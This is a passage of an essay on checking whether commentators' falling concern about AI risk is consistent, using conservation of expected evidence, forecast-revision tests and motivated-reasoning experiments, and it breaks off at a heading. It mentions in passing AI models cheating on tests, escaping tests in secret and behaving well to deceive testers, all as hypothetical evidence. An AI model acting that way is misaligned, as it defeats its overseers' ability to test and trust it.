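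He gives similar advice about people who argue for a fixed conclusion. Listeners should estimate how convincing a case such a person could make regardless of the truth, then respond to how the actual case compares. If a lobbyist for AI companies makes a weaker case for calm than a skilled lobbyist should be able to make, listeners should become slightly more worried. Carlsmith once overheard someone with the opposite bias, who accepted empirical arguments only when they supported concern.

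### Distrusting one's future judgment

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle, *reflection*, under which a person's credence now should equal the credence they expect to have later. It resembles conservation of expected evidence but doesn't assume that the person will reach the later credence by Bayes' rule. Most of the counterexamples critics raised resembled the story of Ulysses, as van Fraassen (1995) acknowledges. Ulysses knew that the Sirens' song would cloud his judgment, so he had no reason to adopt in advance the beliefs he would hold while listening to it. Carlsmith's example is a person with a phobia of flying. She knows she will think a crash much more likely once she is on the plane, and she is right not to raise her estimate beforehand.

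Philosophers care about these exceptions partly because they threaten an argument for Bayes' rule. Briggs explains in *Distorted Reflection* that one can defend both reflection and Bayes' rule by showing that anyone who breaks them will accept a series of bets, made at different times, that is sure to lose money. If rationality doesn't require reflection, that kind of argument is suspect in both cases. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, keeps van Fraassen's principle for learning and other improvements, and adds a similar, backward-looking principle for forgetting and other changes for the worse.

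Suppose Odell had written in 2024 that he would surely worry less by 2026, because people get used to anything, and that this would prove nothing about AI. He could then consistently hold a 20% credence while expecting to hold 10% two years later, because he distrusted his future judgment. But if he does reach 10% in 2026, the same distrust undermines his new credence, unless he can point to something he has learned since.

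Carlsmith thinks habituation is a real danger. A person may have feared that AI would write programs or win a mathematics olympiad. When this happens, they are in the same apartment with the same back pain, and it feels too ordinary to be what they were afraid of. But he also thinks his later self usually deserves more trust because it has more data. If he would defer to a more frightened future self, he thinks he should also defer to a calmer one, who may have noticed that the earlier fear was excessive.

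### Dorst's case for rational drift

In *Rational Polarization* (2023), the MIT philosopher Kevin Dorst argues that rational people can expect their beliefs to move in one direction on average. In his main example, a word puzzle, Haley watches a fair coin toss but doesn't see the result. She then has seven seconds to look at a string of letters with gaps, such as P_A_ET, which can be completed as "planet". Her string can be completed if the coin landed heads, but not if it landed tails. If there is a word, she thinks she has a 50% chance of finding it.

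On the standard view, she learns only whether she has found a word. She has a one in four chance of finding one, which would make her certain of heads. Otherwise her credence in heads falls to 1/3. Her expected credence is 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2, so the theorem holds.

Dorst thinks this leaves something out. A string that can be completed tends to look more like a word, and Haley can be sensitive to this without being sure of it. He therefore proposes that if she misses a word that is there, her credence should be 2/3, while if there is no word, it should be 1/3. Her expected credence is now

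1/2 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 2/3 + 1/4 × 1 = 7/12, or about 58%,

although she starts at 50%. Her new credence is never less accurate than the standard one and is sometimes more accurate. In Dorst's terms her evidence is ambiguous, because when she finds no word, she can't tell whether she ought to be at 1/3 or 2/3. He proves that a rational person can expect this kind of drift only when evidence is ambiguous. He counts an update as rational if the person can expect it to improve their decisions.

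Dorst also ran an experiment with fair coins. People whose puzzles could be completed only after heads ended with an average credence in heads of 57.7%, compared with 36.3% for people whose puzzles could be completed only after tails. Other participants drew marbles from urns. This evidence was also stronger for one result than the other, but it was easy to interpret, and their opinions separated much less. An experimenter could therefore predict the shift, but the results don't establish that the participants reasoned well or, as Dorst acknowledges, that they could have predicted it themselves.

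*Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, a forum post, replies that the ambiguity comes from failing to specify what Haley observes. Either she notices that the string looks like a word or she doesn't. If she has a credence for every combination of what she might notice and how the coin might have landed, Bayes' rule determines what she should believe in each case, and the drift disappears. Dorst answers that this assumes people can always be certain what they have observed, which he denies. He notes that the philosopher Bernhard Salow takes the same predictable drift as a reason to think that rational people are always sure what it is rational to believe.

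A commenter on the post turns the objection into a bet, using an expected later credence in heads of 52%. The commenter pays Dorst 50 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar on heads, and another 48 cents for the right to receive, after the puzzle, a ticket that pays a dollar on tails. Together the tickets cost 98 cents and always pay a dollar. Dorst could refuse to sell the second ticket in advance for 48 cents, since he currently values it at 50. A second commenter asks why he would refuse if he expects to value it at less than 50 cents right after the puzzle. The question is awkward, but refusing does save him from a certain loss.

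An auditor doesn't have to settle this dispute, because Dorst's argument covers fewer declines than it might seem to. It applies to a commentator who searches alarming papers for errors. Finding an error is clear evidence, while failing to find one leaves him wondering whether he missed it. Dorst argues that people's existing beliefs can make flaws in opposing arguments easier to spot, so this commentator's concern might drift downward without dishonesty.

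A single update that is rational by Dorst's standard must still pass the first check. Under his conditions, someone who is certain to be at least 82% confident of safety tomorrow must be at least 82% confident of it today. Marsh, the columnist who was at 20% and planned to go to 15% or 18%, therefore fails on Dorst's view too. His view is more of a problem for the second check, because it allows cases in which a credence can move one way or stay put but never move the other way. Such cases require that the person can't tell what they have learned when their credence stays put, but a reader who sees a published report of misbehavior usually can.

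Larger drifts need a long series of puzzles. Dorst proves that Haley can start at 50% on whether most of the coins landed heads, and yet predict with near certainty that she will become almost sure they did, although each step looks to her like an improvement. This requires her to forget each string of letters while keeping the opinion it gave her. Judged by her starting estimate, her final confidence will be misplaced almost half the time. A commentator who remembers being reassured by fifty incidents, but not the incidents themselves, might be in a similar position. If so, nobody else should find his calm persuasive.

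### What an auditor shouldn't infer

Demski describes several mistakes the principle can lead people to make, some of which would tempt an auditor. One is judging a person's reasoning by the broad category it falls into. People who stop worrying about a danger may often be fooling themselves, but that is a weak reason to reject a particular person's argument when the auditor can read it.

Another mistake is to assume that a belief without a stated reason has no reason behind it. People can have good grounds for a belief without being able to put them into words, so a commentator who struggles to explain a change of mind may still have changed it sensibly. Demski doesn't think listeners must accept every such claim, and he would give such claims much more weight among people who already trust one another's reasoning.

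He also admits he once thought that one should ignore arguments from anyone who had chosen the conclusion first. Under that rule, one would reject a valid mathematical proof because its author had never looked for a disproof. An argument for calm from someone whose employer wants calm may have been chosen for its conclusion, but it can still be right.

### What each excuse would leave in the public record

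- If the danger passed with time, the claim has a fixed end date, and the speaker said beforehand that the years now past were risky. The falls are gradual and no larger than the risk assigned to those years allows.
- If the speaker passed a danger point, as in the river and driving examples, their earlier statements describe it and their concern usually rose on the way there.
- If the earlier estimate was wrong, the speaker names the mistake and revises other conclusions that relied on it, including any comforting ones.
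- If the speaker worked out the consequences of old information, the steps are available for others to repeat. Over the years, some bouts of rethinking have raised their concern.
- If the evidence was selected, the speaker's reading or the developer's reports are mostly reassuring. A speaker who allowed for the selection has at some point treated a missing report as a bad sign.
- If the speaker distrusted their future judgment, there is a dated warning from before the fall. The later, lower credence needs a reason that the warning doesn't cover.
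- If the evidence was ambiguous, the reports that moved the speaker were hard to interpret, and the speaker said so at the time. Clear reports of harm still raised their concern.

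## Testing a series of dated forecasts

Some forecasters repeatedly publish a probability for the same claim. With enough of these forecasts, an auditor can look for patterns that no single revision would reveal. The auditor can test whether earlier forecasts predict the next revision, and whether forecasters change their minds by about as much as they learn. Someone who points at a chart of falling concern and says "it only ever goes down" is running a rough version of the first test.

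### Predicting the next revision

Suppose an auditor has many pairs of credences, each pair giving one forecaster's credence in one claim on two dates. The revision is the later credence minus the earlier one. For a consistent forecaster the average revision is zero whatever the earlier credence was, so the earlier credence shouldn't help anyone predict the revision. To check this, the auditor fits a straight line through the data:

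revision = a + b × earlier credence + error.

*Martingale Score* proves that b should be zero. The slope b is the covariance of the revision and the earlier credence, divided by the variance of the earlier credence. That covariance is the average of the revision times the earlier credence, minus the product of their averages. Among forecasts that start at any given credence p, the revisions average zero, so p times the revision also averages zero. Both terms of the covariance are therefore zero, and so is b.

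If b is positive, worried people tend to become more worried relative to calm people. With a slope of 0.1, for example, the average revision would be 6 points higher among forecasters at 80% than among those at 20%. If the slope is negative, high credences tend to fall relative to low ones.

A slope of zero doesn't rule out bias. If a columnist's concern drops by 3 points every quarter wherever it starts, b is zero but a is −3 points. An auditor interested in falling concern should therefore also check whether the average revision is zero, across many claims worded so that a higher credence means more danger. Augenblick and Rabin tried this simpler test on simulated forecasters who started at 60% when they should have started at 50%. With 100 series of forecasts from each forecaster, the test detected 52% of these forecasters. It detected almost none of those who started correctly but overreacted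 to evidence.

The auditor can also replace the earlier credence with the previous revision. A positive slope then means momentum, which suggests forecasters take in news too slowly. A negative slope means they tend to reverse themselves. *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* applied this idea to about 1,000 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, a website that combines the forecasts of thousands of users. In general, a forecast that rose one day tended to fall the next, probably because forecasts on the less popular questions were noisy. The most popular questions showed slight momentum from one day to the next, with a correlation of perhaps 0.1, but none over two days.

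A commenter on that post warns that the theorem doesn't hold for log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, which forecasters often use. The engineer who starts at 20% and will go to 40% or 13.3% has an average future credence of 20%, but her average log-odds drop from −1.39 to −1.51. The auditor should therefore run the regression on probabilities.

### Movement and uncertainty

Augenblick and Rabin's test, published in *The Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2021, compares the movement in a person's credence with the reduction in its uncertainty. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the credence. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is the credence, so it is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. Augenblick and Rabin prove that over any stretch of time, a consistent person's expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty.

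Let p be the credence now and d the next change in it. The new uncertainty is

(p + d)(1 − p − d) = p(1 − p) + d(1 − 2p) − d².

The reduction in uncertainty is therefore d² − d(1 − 2p). Movement is d², so

movement − reduction = d(1 − 2p).

Because the person already knows p, and d averages zero by conservation of expected evidence, the right-hand side also averages zero. The same holds for every later change, so the two totals are equal on average over any number of changes.

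For the engineer, a bad result has a 25% chance and would produce movement of 0.04 and raise uncertainty from 0.16 to 0.24. A clean result has a 75% chance and would produce movement of 0.0044 and lower uncertainty by 0.0444. The expected movement is 25% × 0.04 + 75% × 0.0044, or 0.0133. The expected reduction in uncertainty is 75% × 0.0444 − 25% × 0.08, also 0.0133.

If the forecaster eventually learns whether the claim is true, uncertainty ends at zero, so the expected movement over the whole series equals the initial uncertainty. For a forecaster who starts at 20%, this is 0.16.

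The formula d(1 − 2p) also shows a weakness of the test for this purpose. A fall in concern counts as too little movement below 50% and too much above it. The test detects a pull toward or away from 50%, and is no more sensitive to falling concern than to rising concern.

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to three sets of data in the 2019 version of their paper. The ratio of movement to uncertainty reduction should be 1.

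| Data | Size | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers forecasting world events, 2011–2014 | 3,408 people, 291 events | 1.20 |
| Win probabilities computed by the baseball website FanGraphs, 2006–2010 | 11,753 games | 0.93 |
| Odds on the betting exchange Betfair during sports matches, 2006–2014 | 286,257 events | 1.05 |

All three ratios differ from 1 by more than chance would explain, though the Betfair figure dropped to 1.01 without very small trades. The volunteers' forecasts moved 20% too much. Excess movement looks like a personal trait, since people who showed it in the first half of a year tended to show it in the second half. Careless reporting could explain the excess only if the volunteers' stated figures missed their real credences by a standard deviation of 13 points when those credences were near 50%, which seems implausible.

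A commentator whose ratio is 1.2 updates about as well as an average volunteer in a forecasting study, so the inconsistency is real but common.

### Why the survivors look guilty

The forecaster described earlier lowered their credence in a disaster from 20% to zero over five quiet periods, in steps of 3 to 5 points. The squares of those five changes add up to 0.008, while uncertainty fell from 0.16 to zero. Dividing the sum by the drop in uncertainty gives a ratio of 0.05, which looks like a gross failure.

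Yet this forecaster is consistent. The missing movement is in the histories where disaster came and the credence jumped to 100%.

| What happens | Chance | Movement | Chance × movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster in period 1 | 4% | 0.640 | 0.0256 |
| Disaster in period 2 | 4% | 0.696 | 0.0278 |
| Disaster in period 3 | 4% | 0.759 | 0.0303 |
| Disaster in period 4 | 4% | 0.830 | 0.0332 |
| Disaster in period 5 | 4% | 0.913 | 0.0365 |
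| No disaster | 80% | 0.008 | 0.0065 |

The last column adds up to 0.16, apart from rounding. An auditor who can study only the survivors will see the bottom row and wrongly find fault with a perfect reasoner.

The regression fails in the same way. If three such forecasters start at 10%, 20% and 40%, their credences fall by 1.8, 3.3 and 5.2 percentage points after one quiet period. Regressing these changes on the starting credences gives a slope of about −0.11. Every later revision is also downward, so a test for momentum would detect it.

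Augenblick and Rabin give an example in which the credence rises. A politician will lose an election if he makes a gaffe on any day before it. While he avoids gaffes, an observer's credence in his victory rises in tiny steps. With enough steps, a standard statistical test would wrongly find the observer inconsistent, at any chosen level of confidence.

To test forecasts of danger fairly, an auditor therefore needs a collection of claims in which some of the dangers happened.

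### How many series are enough

A single series can never show that someone moved too little. Augenblick and Rabin show that, for any amount of movement, however small, some consistent forecaster who starts at 20% would have an 80% chance of moving no more than that. A single series can show too much movement, but only if the movement is very large. Their formula implies that a consistent forecaster who starts at 20% has at most a 5% chance of total movement above 2.2. A commentator going back and forth between 20% and 60% would need fourteen moves to exceed that.

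With several series, the auditor can average the differences between movement and reduction and test whether the average is further from zero than chance would explain. Augenblick and Rabin recommend this only when the total movement is at least 3. A settled series that starts at 20% is expected to contribute 0.16, so the auditor would need about 19 such series, or about 64 if the forecasts start at 5%.

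The test often misses forecasters who overreact to evidence. In simulations, it detected moderate overreaction 10% of the time with 10 series of forecasts, 23% with 30 and 62% with 100. It wrongly flagged about 5% of consistent forecasters, as designed, but this rate rose to 35% when there were only 10 series and each piece of evidence was very strong.

The series must also be independent of one another. If a hundred people forecast the same catastrophe, the same news shifts their forecasts and one outcome settles every forecast, so the auditor has much closer to one series than a hundred.

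Someone who states a credence only after striking events, leaving gaps in the record, still satisfies the theorem over the whole series if the auditor adds the final outcome at the end. For a claim about the year 2100, the auditor can't do this until the outcome is known.

### Public forecasts of AI catastrophe

No public series of forecasts on AI catastrophe comes close to meeting these requirements. Carlsmith's change from 5% to more than 10% is a single revision. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 panel lasted eight weeks, so a participant who revised every week would have made only eight revisions, all on one claim.

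Metaculus has the longest public records. Since 2018 it has asked for the chance that, by 2100, AI will cause a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity within five years. According to *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, the combined forecast was 3.06% in June 2022 and 6.16% in September 2023. Movement was 0.001, and uncertainty rose by 0.028. A consistent forecaster at 3.06% could have given at most a 50% chance of ever reaching 6.16%, so a rise like this is unremarkable.

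Two related Metaculus questions have more data points. The one in *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018) is whether AI would be the cause if a global catastrophe occurred, and the one in *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019) is whether an AI catastrophe, if one occurred, would kill at least 95% of people. Saved copies of the two pages lack reliable dates, but they can probably be ordered by the number of forecasters listed, which normally only grows. That number ranges from 368 to 410 for the first question and from 226 to 241 for the second.

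| Question | Combined forecasts in order | Movement | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would AI be the cause? | 35%, 35%, 36.9%, 30%, 28% | 0.006 | 0.026 |
| Would it kill 95%? | 68%, 57%, 45% | 0.027 | −0.030 |

Both forecasts fell, but by the formula the one about the cause moved too little and the one about deaths moved too much. The same quirk in the formula explains the difference, since the forecast about the cause stays below 50% and the one about deaths starts above it. Neither result means much, because total movement is about a hundredth of what Augenblick and Rabin recommend.

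These numbers can also change without anyone changing their mind about AI. Metaculus calculates its community forecast as a median weighted by time, so the figure can change because different people are answering. Both questions are also conditional, so the chance that AI would be the cause can fall because people have become more worried about nuclear war.

The forecasts may not be the forecasters' real credences. One Metaculus user joked that the best strategy on a question about human extinction is to give the lowest possible probability, because nobody will be around to collect points if it happens. A commenter on *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* thinks some forecasters take this seriously. Another replies that they will almost certainly be dead by 2100 anyway, so even a slight concern for accuracy should outweigh the points.

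A better source would be one person's forecasts on dozens of AI questions that resolve within a year or two, such as whether a particular kind of incident will occur. Some of the feared events would happen, so the record wouldn't be limited to cases where they didn't. It would show how that person updates in general, but the auditor would still have to assume that they update the same way about catastrophe.

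### The Martingale Score

Language models can produce many series of forecasts, which human commentators don't. In *Martingale Score*, Zhonghao He, Tianyi Qiu and colleagues had six models forecast real events, judge opinions posted on a Reddit forum to invite counterarguments, and decide whether a conference should accept a scientific paper. The models either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of themselves. Another model, GPT-4o, read the text and assigned a probability to the answer after each step. The score is the slope from regressing each change in probability on the probability before it.

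When the models reasoned step by step, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, instructions and type of question. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for opinions. These figures are per step, so the effect can build up over a long answer. Telling a model to be critical of its prior opinion hardly reduced the effect, but debate did reduce it. In forecasting, setups with larger slopes were less accurate, and those with slopes near 0.04 did worse than answering 50% every time. The researchers didn't find this link for paper reviews, which they attribute to noisy acceptance decisions.

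An auditor could apply the method to written statements, since GPT-4o needed no explicit numbers. Two people who rated some of the same texts agreed fairly well with GPT-4o (correlations of 0.88 and 0.72), but they covered only 20 and 18 problems.

Auditing a columnist would require three changes to the study's method. The study asked GPT-4o for its own probability, as an independent observer, after it read each step. This measures how persuasive GPT-4o finds the text, but the auditor needs to know what the writer believes. The auditor should also compare pieces written on different dates, because a columnist usually knows the conclusion before writing the first paragraph, so the opening of a column doesn't show the writer's prior. Finally, the auditor would need statements on many separate claims. The study used more than 100 questions for each setup, and few columnists have publicly revised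 their views that often.

Misreadings can also produce a negative slope even if the writer's views never change. Suppose a coder reads a January column as 30% when the writer meant 20%. The coder probably won't make the same mistake with the June column, so the writer will seem to have become less concerned. Readings that are too high will tend to be followed by lower ones, and the reverse. Other models' ratings in the study had a correlation of about 0.75 with GPT-4o's. If that means a quarter of the variation in any coder's readings is error, a perfectly consistent writer would show a slope of about −0.25, much further from zero than the average scores in the study. The study probably avoided most of this problem because GPT-4o read each chain of reasoning in one go.

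An auditor who already has two coders can avoid much of the problem by using one coder's reading of the January column as the earlier credence in the regression and calculating the revision from the other coder's readings of both columns. A mistake by either coder then affects only one side of the equation.

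## Judging whether a decline was motivated

The two checks and the statistical tests on dated forecasts all compare a person's statements with one another. If the statements are inconsistent, the person has made a mistake by their own reasoning, but the arithmetic can't show why. Marsh, the columnist who planned to be reassured by either result of a safety test, started at 20% and planned to move to either 15% or 18%. He could have arrived at those figures because he owns shares in the developer and wants its models to be safe, or because he wrote the column in a hurry and never did the sum.

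### Rival causes and their traces

Motivated reasoning is one of several possible causes of a decline in concern. Some of the others affect what a person believes, and some affect only what the person says in public.

| Cause | What happens | Trace in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Repetition dulls the speaker's reaction | Reassuring reports lose their effect too, and an unfamiliar kind of incident brings the alarm back |
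| Forgetting earlier statements | The speaker no longer remembers what they said would worry them | Similar contradictions on subjects where they have nothing at stake, and a correction when someone shows them the old quotation |
| Loose wording | The speaker describes one credence in different words | The contradiction disappears when the speaker gives a number or another coder reads the statement |
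| Speaking for an employer | The speaker states an organization's position | The change dates from the new job, and the phrasing matches the organization's documents |
| Strategic reassurance | The speaker hides concern, perhaps to prevent panic or regulation | The speaker is calmer in front of the public than in front of specialists in the same month |
| Motivated reasoning | The speaker believes the conclusion because they want to | The speaker is equally calm in private, judges welcome findings by easier standards, and changes their mind when their interests change |

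If an apparent decline comes from loose wording, an employer's script or strategic reassurance, the speaker's concern may not have fallen. Strategic reassurance is a kind of deception and arguably worse than motivated reasoning, but accusing someone of it requires different evidence. The causes can also combine. For example, a consultant who spends a year explaining why a client's models are safe may end up believing it.

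Habituation is easy to confuse with learning. Suppose three reports of models cheating on tests raise a reader's credence in a danger from 10% to 20%. A fourth report should hardly move her, because she now expects models to cheat, so her weaker reaction is not a sign of a problem. But the first three reports are still true, and her credence should stay near 20% until she learns something reassuring. If she is back at 10% a year later and can't say what reassured her, she has probably become habituated or forgotten why she was worried. This can happen to anyone who judges danger partly by how frightened they feel.

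Habituation should dull good news too, so a reader who is bored by the tenth report of cheating should also be bored by the tenth clean safety report. If she is unmoved by the bad reports but still finds every clean one comforting, habituation explains her reaction to the bad reports but not to the clean ones.

### Reacting too little to grave news

People also misjudge the strength of evidence, even when they don't care what it shows. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, tested this with a green deck and a purple deck of cards. One deck had more diamonds than spades, and the other had the same surplus of spades. A computer picked either deck with equal probability, and each participant saw one card from it and estimated the chance that the deck was green. If the green deck is 60% diamonds and the purple deck is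 60% spades, a diamond should raise that estimate from 50% to 60%.

Augenblick and colleagues gave 500 people decks of 16 different strengths, from almost evenly split to about 95% one suit. Earlier experiments had rarely used decks weaker than 60%, and had mostly found that people react too little to evidence. These participants also reacted too little to cards from strong decks, but they reacted too much to cards from decks weaker than 60%, treating the weakest cards as about twice as informative as they were. The switch came at about 64%, where a card has a likelihood ratio of about 1.8.

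The researchers' explanation is that people usually know which way news should move their beliefs but not how far, so they settle on a moderate change. In a later study, 500 basketball fans overreacted to baskets in the first quarter, which are weak evidence of who will win, and underreacted to baskets in the fourth. Betting and financial markets showed a similar pattern. *Over- and Underreaction to Information* (Ba, Bohren and Imas, 2024) offers a related explanation and reports an experiment that confirmed many of the card results.

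The card data fit a curve in which people on average perceive a signal's strength as 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76, where strength is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. To apply this to AI incidents, suppose a reader has a 20% credence that a developer's models are dangerous. She thinks the chance of a serious incident in any month is 12% if they are dangerous and 2% if they aren't. An incident then has a likelihood ratio of 6, and a month without one has a ratio of 0.90.

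| Point in time | Consistent reader | Reader who follows the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 20% |
| After ten quiet months | 7.9% | 4.7% |
| After a serious incident in month eleven | 33.8% | 16.3% |

The second reader updates too much on each quiet month and too little on the incident. She ends up less concerned than she started, when the incident should have left her much more concerned, but a wish to be reassured played no part in this. Her beliefs do violate the theorem, because before the first month her expected credence at the end of it is 18.8%, not 20%.

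The example goes beyond the data, since the researchers fitted the curve to single cards from two equally likely decks. It also assumes that the reader reacts to each month separately, which matters because participants who saw three cards at once gave them less weight than a single card of equal strength. Augenblick and colleagues add that the pattern may not hold when people ignore weak news or aren't sure which way the news points. Both problems are common with news about AI.

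Even so, an auditor shouldn't treat a muted response to a grave incident as a sign of motive. Nearly all the participants moved in the right direction, though, so underreaction can explain a small rise in concern where a large one was due, but not a fall. It therefore doesn't excuse Marsh's plan to go down to 18% after a bad result.

### Experiments that isolate motive

People often distrust unwelcome news, but they may distrust it because it surprises them. Suppose a reader is 90% sure that some figure is below 10. A source that is equally likely to be always right or always wrong tells her it is above 10. Whatever she hopes the figure is, she should think there is only a 10% chance that the source is always right.

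Michael Thaler, one of the researchers behind the card study, found a way around this. In *The Fake News Effect* (Thaler 2020), he asked Americans factual questions on politically charged subjects. One question gave the 2008 murder rate, 54 per million people, and asked for the rate at the end of Barack Obama's presidency. Participants gave the answer they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then saw either a message that the true figure was higher than their answer or a message that it was lower. The message came from either "True News", which was always right, or "Fake News", which was always wrong, and participants estimated the chance that it came from True News.

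A consistent person learns nothing about the source from this message. She has just said that the true figure is equally likely to be above or below her guess. True News sends "greater" when the figure is above her guess and Fake News sends it when the figure is below, so each had a 50% chance of sending it, and the likelihood ratio is 1. If people trust "greater" more than "less", something other than the evidence is affecting them.

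The 897 participants who passed the attention checks and preferred one party to the other rated messages that suited their party as 9 percentage points more likely to be true than messages that didn't. The gap appeared on eight of the nine political topics and was wider among strong partisans. Trust in messages on neutral subjects, such as the latitude of the center of the United States, fell in between. A replication a year later, with a new sample, gave the same results. Thaler doubts that participants were cheering for their side rather than saying what they believed. When they could revise their guesses, they were more likely to follow messages that suited their party, which they would have had no reason to do if they had already cheered for it with their first guess.

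Hoping for good news doesn't seem to be enough to distort judgment. *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* tested more than 1,500 people for the same effect with good news about the world, such as higher cancer survival or lower infant mortality, and found none. Nearly everyone would like AI to be safe, so that wish alone is a poor reason to suspect a particular commentator. Party loyalty and participants' opinions of their own performance did distort judgment, so an auditor should look for a stake of that kind, such as an affiliation or a reputation built on an earlier prediction.

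Evidence about how people respond to news about themselves is more mixed. Möbius, Niederle and colleagues (2022), in *Managing Self-Confidence*, found that people gave more weight to good news about their own performance than to bad news. Of the eight such experiments that Thaler lists, three found this asymmetry and five did not. Coutts (2018), in *Good news and bad news are still news*, compared news about the participants themselves, news that affected their earnings, and news that didn't matter to them. Participants weighted good and bad news unequally in all three cases, even when the news didn't matter to them, and he warns against treating unequal weighting as a sign of motivated reasoning. Barron (2020), in *Belief updating*, found no asymmetry in reactions to financial news. But Kozakiewicz (2024), in *Belief-Based Utility and Signal Interpretation*, found a strong asymmetry, using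 a control condition designed to isolate the effect of how the news felt.

Two further findings suggest where motivated reasoning might occur. UniDistance's *The evolution and economic consequences of overconfidence* describes an experiment in which people updated optimistically about their own rank when they didn't expect to learn it soon, and neutrally when they did. Few people making forecasts about 2100 will live to see whether they were right, so such forecasts leave plenty of room for motivated reasoning. In the other experiment, people who received bad news about their performance on an intelligence test played down how much the test mattered to them. A commentator might similarly decide, after a model breaks out of a test, that breaking out of tests was never an important warning sign.

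### Looking for motive in public statements

The auditor can now open the separate file with the suspicion that Odell, the newsletter writer, has taken a consulting job with an AI company. Suppose he has, and the contract began in July 2026. His estimate fell between March and September, so the timing is consistent with a motivated decline. But he said it fell because the scare had come early and in public, and in May he had said that a hidden escape would worry him because secrecy would leave no time to respond. He therefore held the view behind his September reassurance before he had the contract, which counts in his favor. The auditor should report this alongside the date of the contract.

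Interests can also favor continued concern. If Odell's subscribers pay him to be alarming, becoming calmer costs him money, so the fall in his concern is harder to explain by motive.

The next comparison is between the standards of proof that the speaker applies to alarming and reassuring findings. Someone with a 5% credence in danger should examine alarming reports harder than reassuring ones, for the same reason that the reader with the 90% belief distrusted her source. Unequal scrutiny is suspicious only when the speaker should have found both findings about equally surprising, or when the same objection applies to both. Suppose a clean result on a test reassured Marsh in the spring, and he later dismisses a bad result on the same test because the test was contrived. If the test is too contrived to tell dangerous models from harmless ones, both results have a likelihood ratio of 1, and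 the clean one should not have reassured him.

The length of a rebuttal is a poor guide to how closely the speaker scrutinized a claim, and the content of their objections is more useful. Thaler's participants spent 14.6 seconds on welcome messages and 14.8 seconds on unwelcome ones, yet trusted them differently.

An interviewer could borrow Thaler's design. They could ask a commentator to estimate the share of leading models that will cheat on some test, giving a figure the commentator thinks is equally likely to be too high or too low. They could then describe a report that found a higher or lower share and ask how reliable the report seems. One answer would reveal almost nothing, because the commentator would see only one version of the report. Thaler's average rests on 7,902 ratings, and few columnists would agree to give even fifty.

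Comparing people with different interests is usually more practical. Suppose 20 commentators respond to the same incident. Concern falls for seven of the ten who work with AI companies and for two of the ten who don't. If working with AI companies made no difference, a gap at least that large in that direction would occur by chance about 3.5% of the time.

That still wouldn't show that the work changed anyone's mind. People who already thought AI was safe may have been more willing to take the jobs, and they may have had consistent reasons to read the incident differently. *How people update beliefs about climate change* reports that people who strongly believed in man-made climate change shifted more after unexpectedly bad news than after unexpectedly good news, while people with weaker beliefs did the opposite. Thaler counts that study among those that don't fully rule out Bayesian updating.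 A better comparison would follow the same commentators before and after they took the jobs, and include a subject in which none of them had a stake. Even then, the result would describe only the group, and three of the ten in the example didn't become less concerned.

### Is this an attack on the person?

Critics may call this an ad hominem argument, one that attacks the speaker instead of answering what they said. That objection fails for the two checks, because Marsh's reactions would conflict no matter who paid him. It is stronger when the auditor asks about contracts, since a motive is no reason to reject an argument that readers can check for themselves.

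Motive matters when the audience has to take the speaker's word. Most people who hear an expert say "I've looked into this and I'm less worried" can't look into it themselves, so it is reasonable to ask what besides the evidence might have shaped the expert's judgment, as a court does with an expert witness.

The critics are right that the accusation is too easy to make. Everyone has some interest, including auditors, who are more likely to attract attention if they catch someone. The case is also usually weak. Suppose an auditor thinks one in four failed checks comes from motivated reasoning, which is odds of 1 to 3. A fall in concern soon after a new contract might be three times as probable if the speaker was motivated, which brings the odds to 1 to 1. If unequal scrutiny is twice as probable under motivated reasoning, and independent of the timing, the odds rise to 2 to 1. These ratios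 are guesses, but an auditor who accepts them and announces that the speaker was motivated will be wrong a third of the time.

Conservation of expected evidence also applies to the auditor's own suspicion. An auditor who would treat a long explanation from Odell as rationalizing, and a refusal to explain as hiding something, is reasoning like Spee's inquisitors. Before examining the speaker's interests, the auditor should write down which findings would make a motivated decline less likely, such as a decline that began well before the contract or an equally lopsided record on subjects where the speaker has no stake.

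### Wording the verdict

The wording should claim no more than the weakest necessary step supports. The examples below concern Marsh.

| What the auditor has found | Suitable wording |
|---|---|
| Too few statements | "Marsh has said too little about this claim for a check." |
| A conflict that depends on a doubtful reading | "These columns conflict if 'disaster' means the same thing in both, and Marsh may not have meant that." |
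| A fall in concern, and no sign of anything that would have raised it | "Marsh became less concerned after the clean result. I found nothing in 74 earlier pieces that he said would worry him more." |
| A fall planned for every outcome | "Marsh said either result would lower his 20% estimate. By his own reasoning, the estimate was too high or one of the reactions was mistaken." |
| A clear conflict, with evidence about interests and rival causes | "Marsh's reactions conflict, and the change followed his contract with the developer. Motivated reasoning would explain this, and so would speaking for a client." |
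| Direct evidence, such as an admission | "Marsh wrote in 2027 that he had talked himself out of worrying because he needed the work." |

Without direct evidence, an auditor should go no further than the fifth wording, which also includes the remaining rival cause in the same sentence. Calling the change "convenient" or "interesting" is worse than making the accusation openly, because readers will still take it as an accusation, but the auditor never has to defend it.

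The auditor should show Marsh the verdict before publication and let him reply. He may point to a column that the search missed, or explain that he meant something else by "disaster". If his reply resolves the conflict, the auditor should drop the finding and not search the rest of the file for another.

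## Applying the same check to rising concern

Critics accuse people who worry about AI of the opposite fault: treating a model's misbehavior as proof of danger and its good behavior as proof that it is deceiving its testers. Someone who reasoned this way would grow more worried after either result, as Spee's inquisitors grew more suspicious after either answer.

Yudkowsky, the usual target of this charge, warned against the same mistake in 2007. *Conservation of Expected Evidence* discusses the claim that an absence of sabotage showed that a secret Japanese-American "Fifth Column" existed. He replied that anyone who believed this would have to treat actual sabotage as evidence against a Fifth Column.

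### The poisoned cookies

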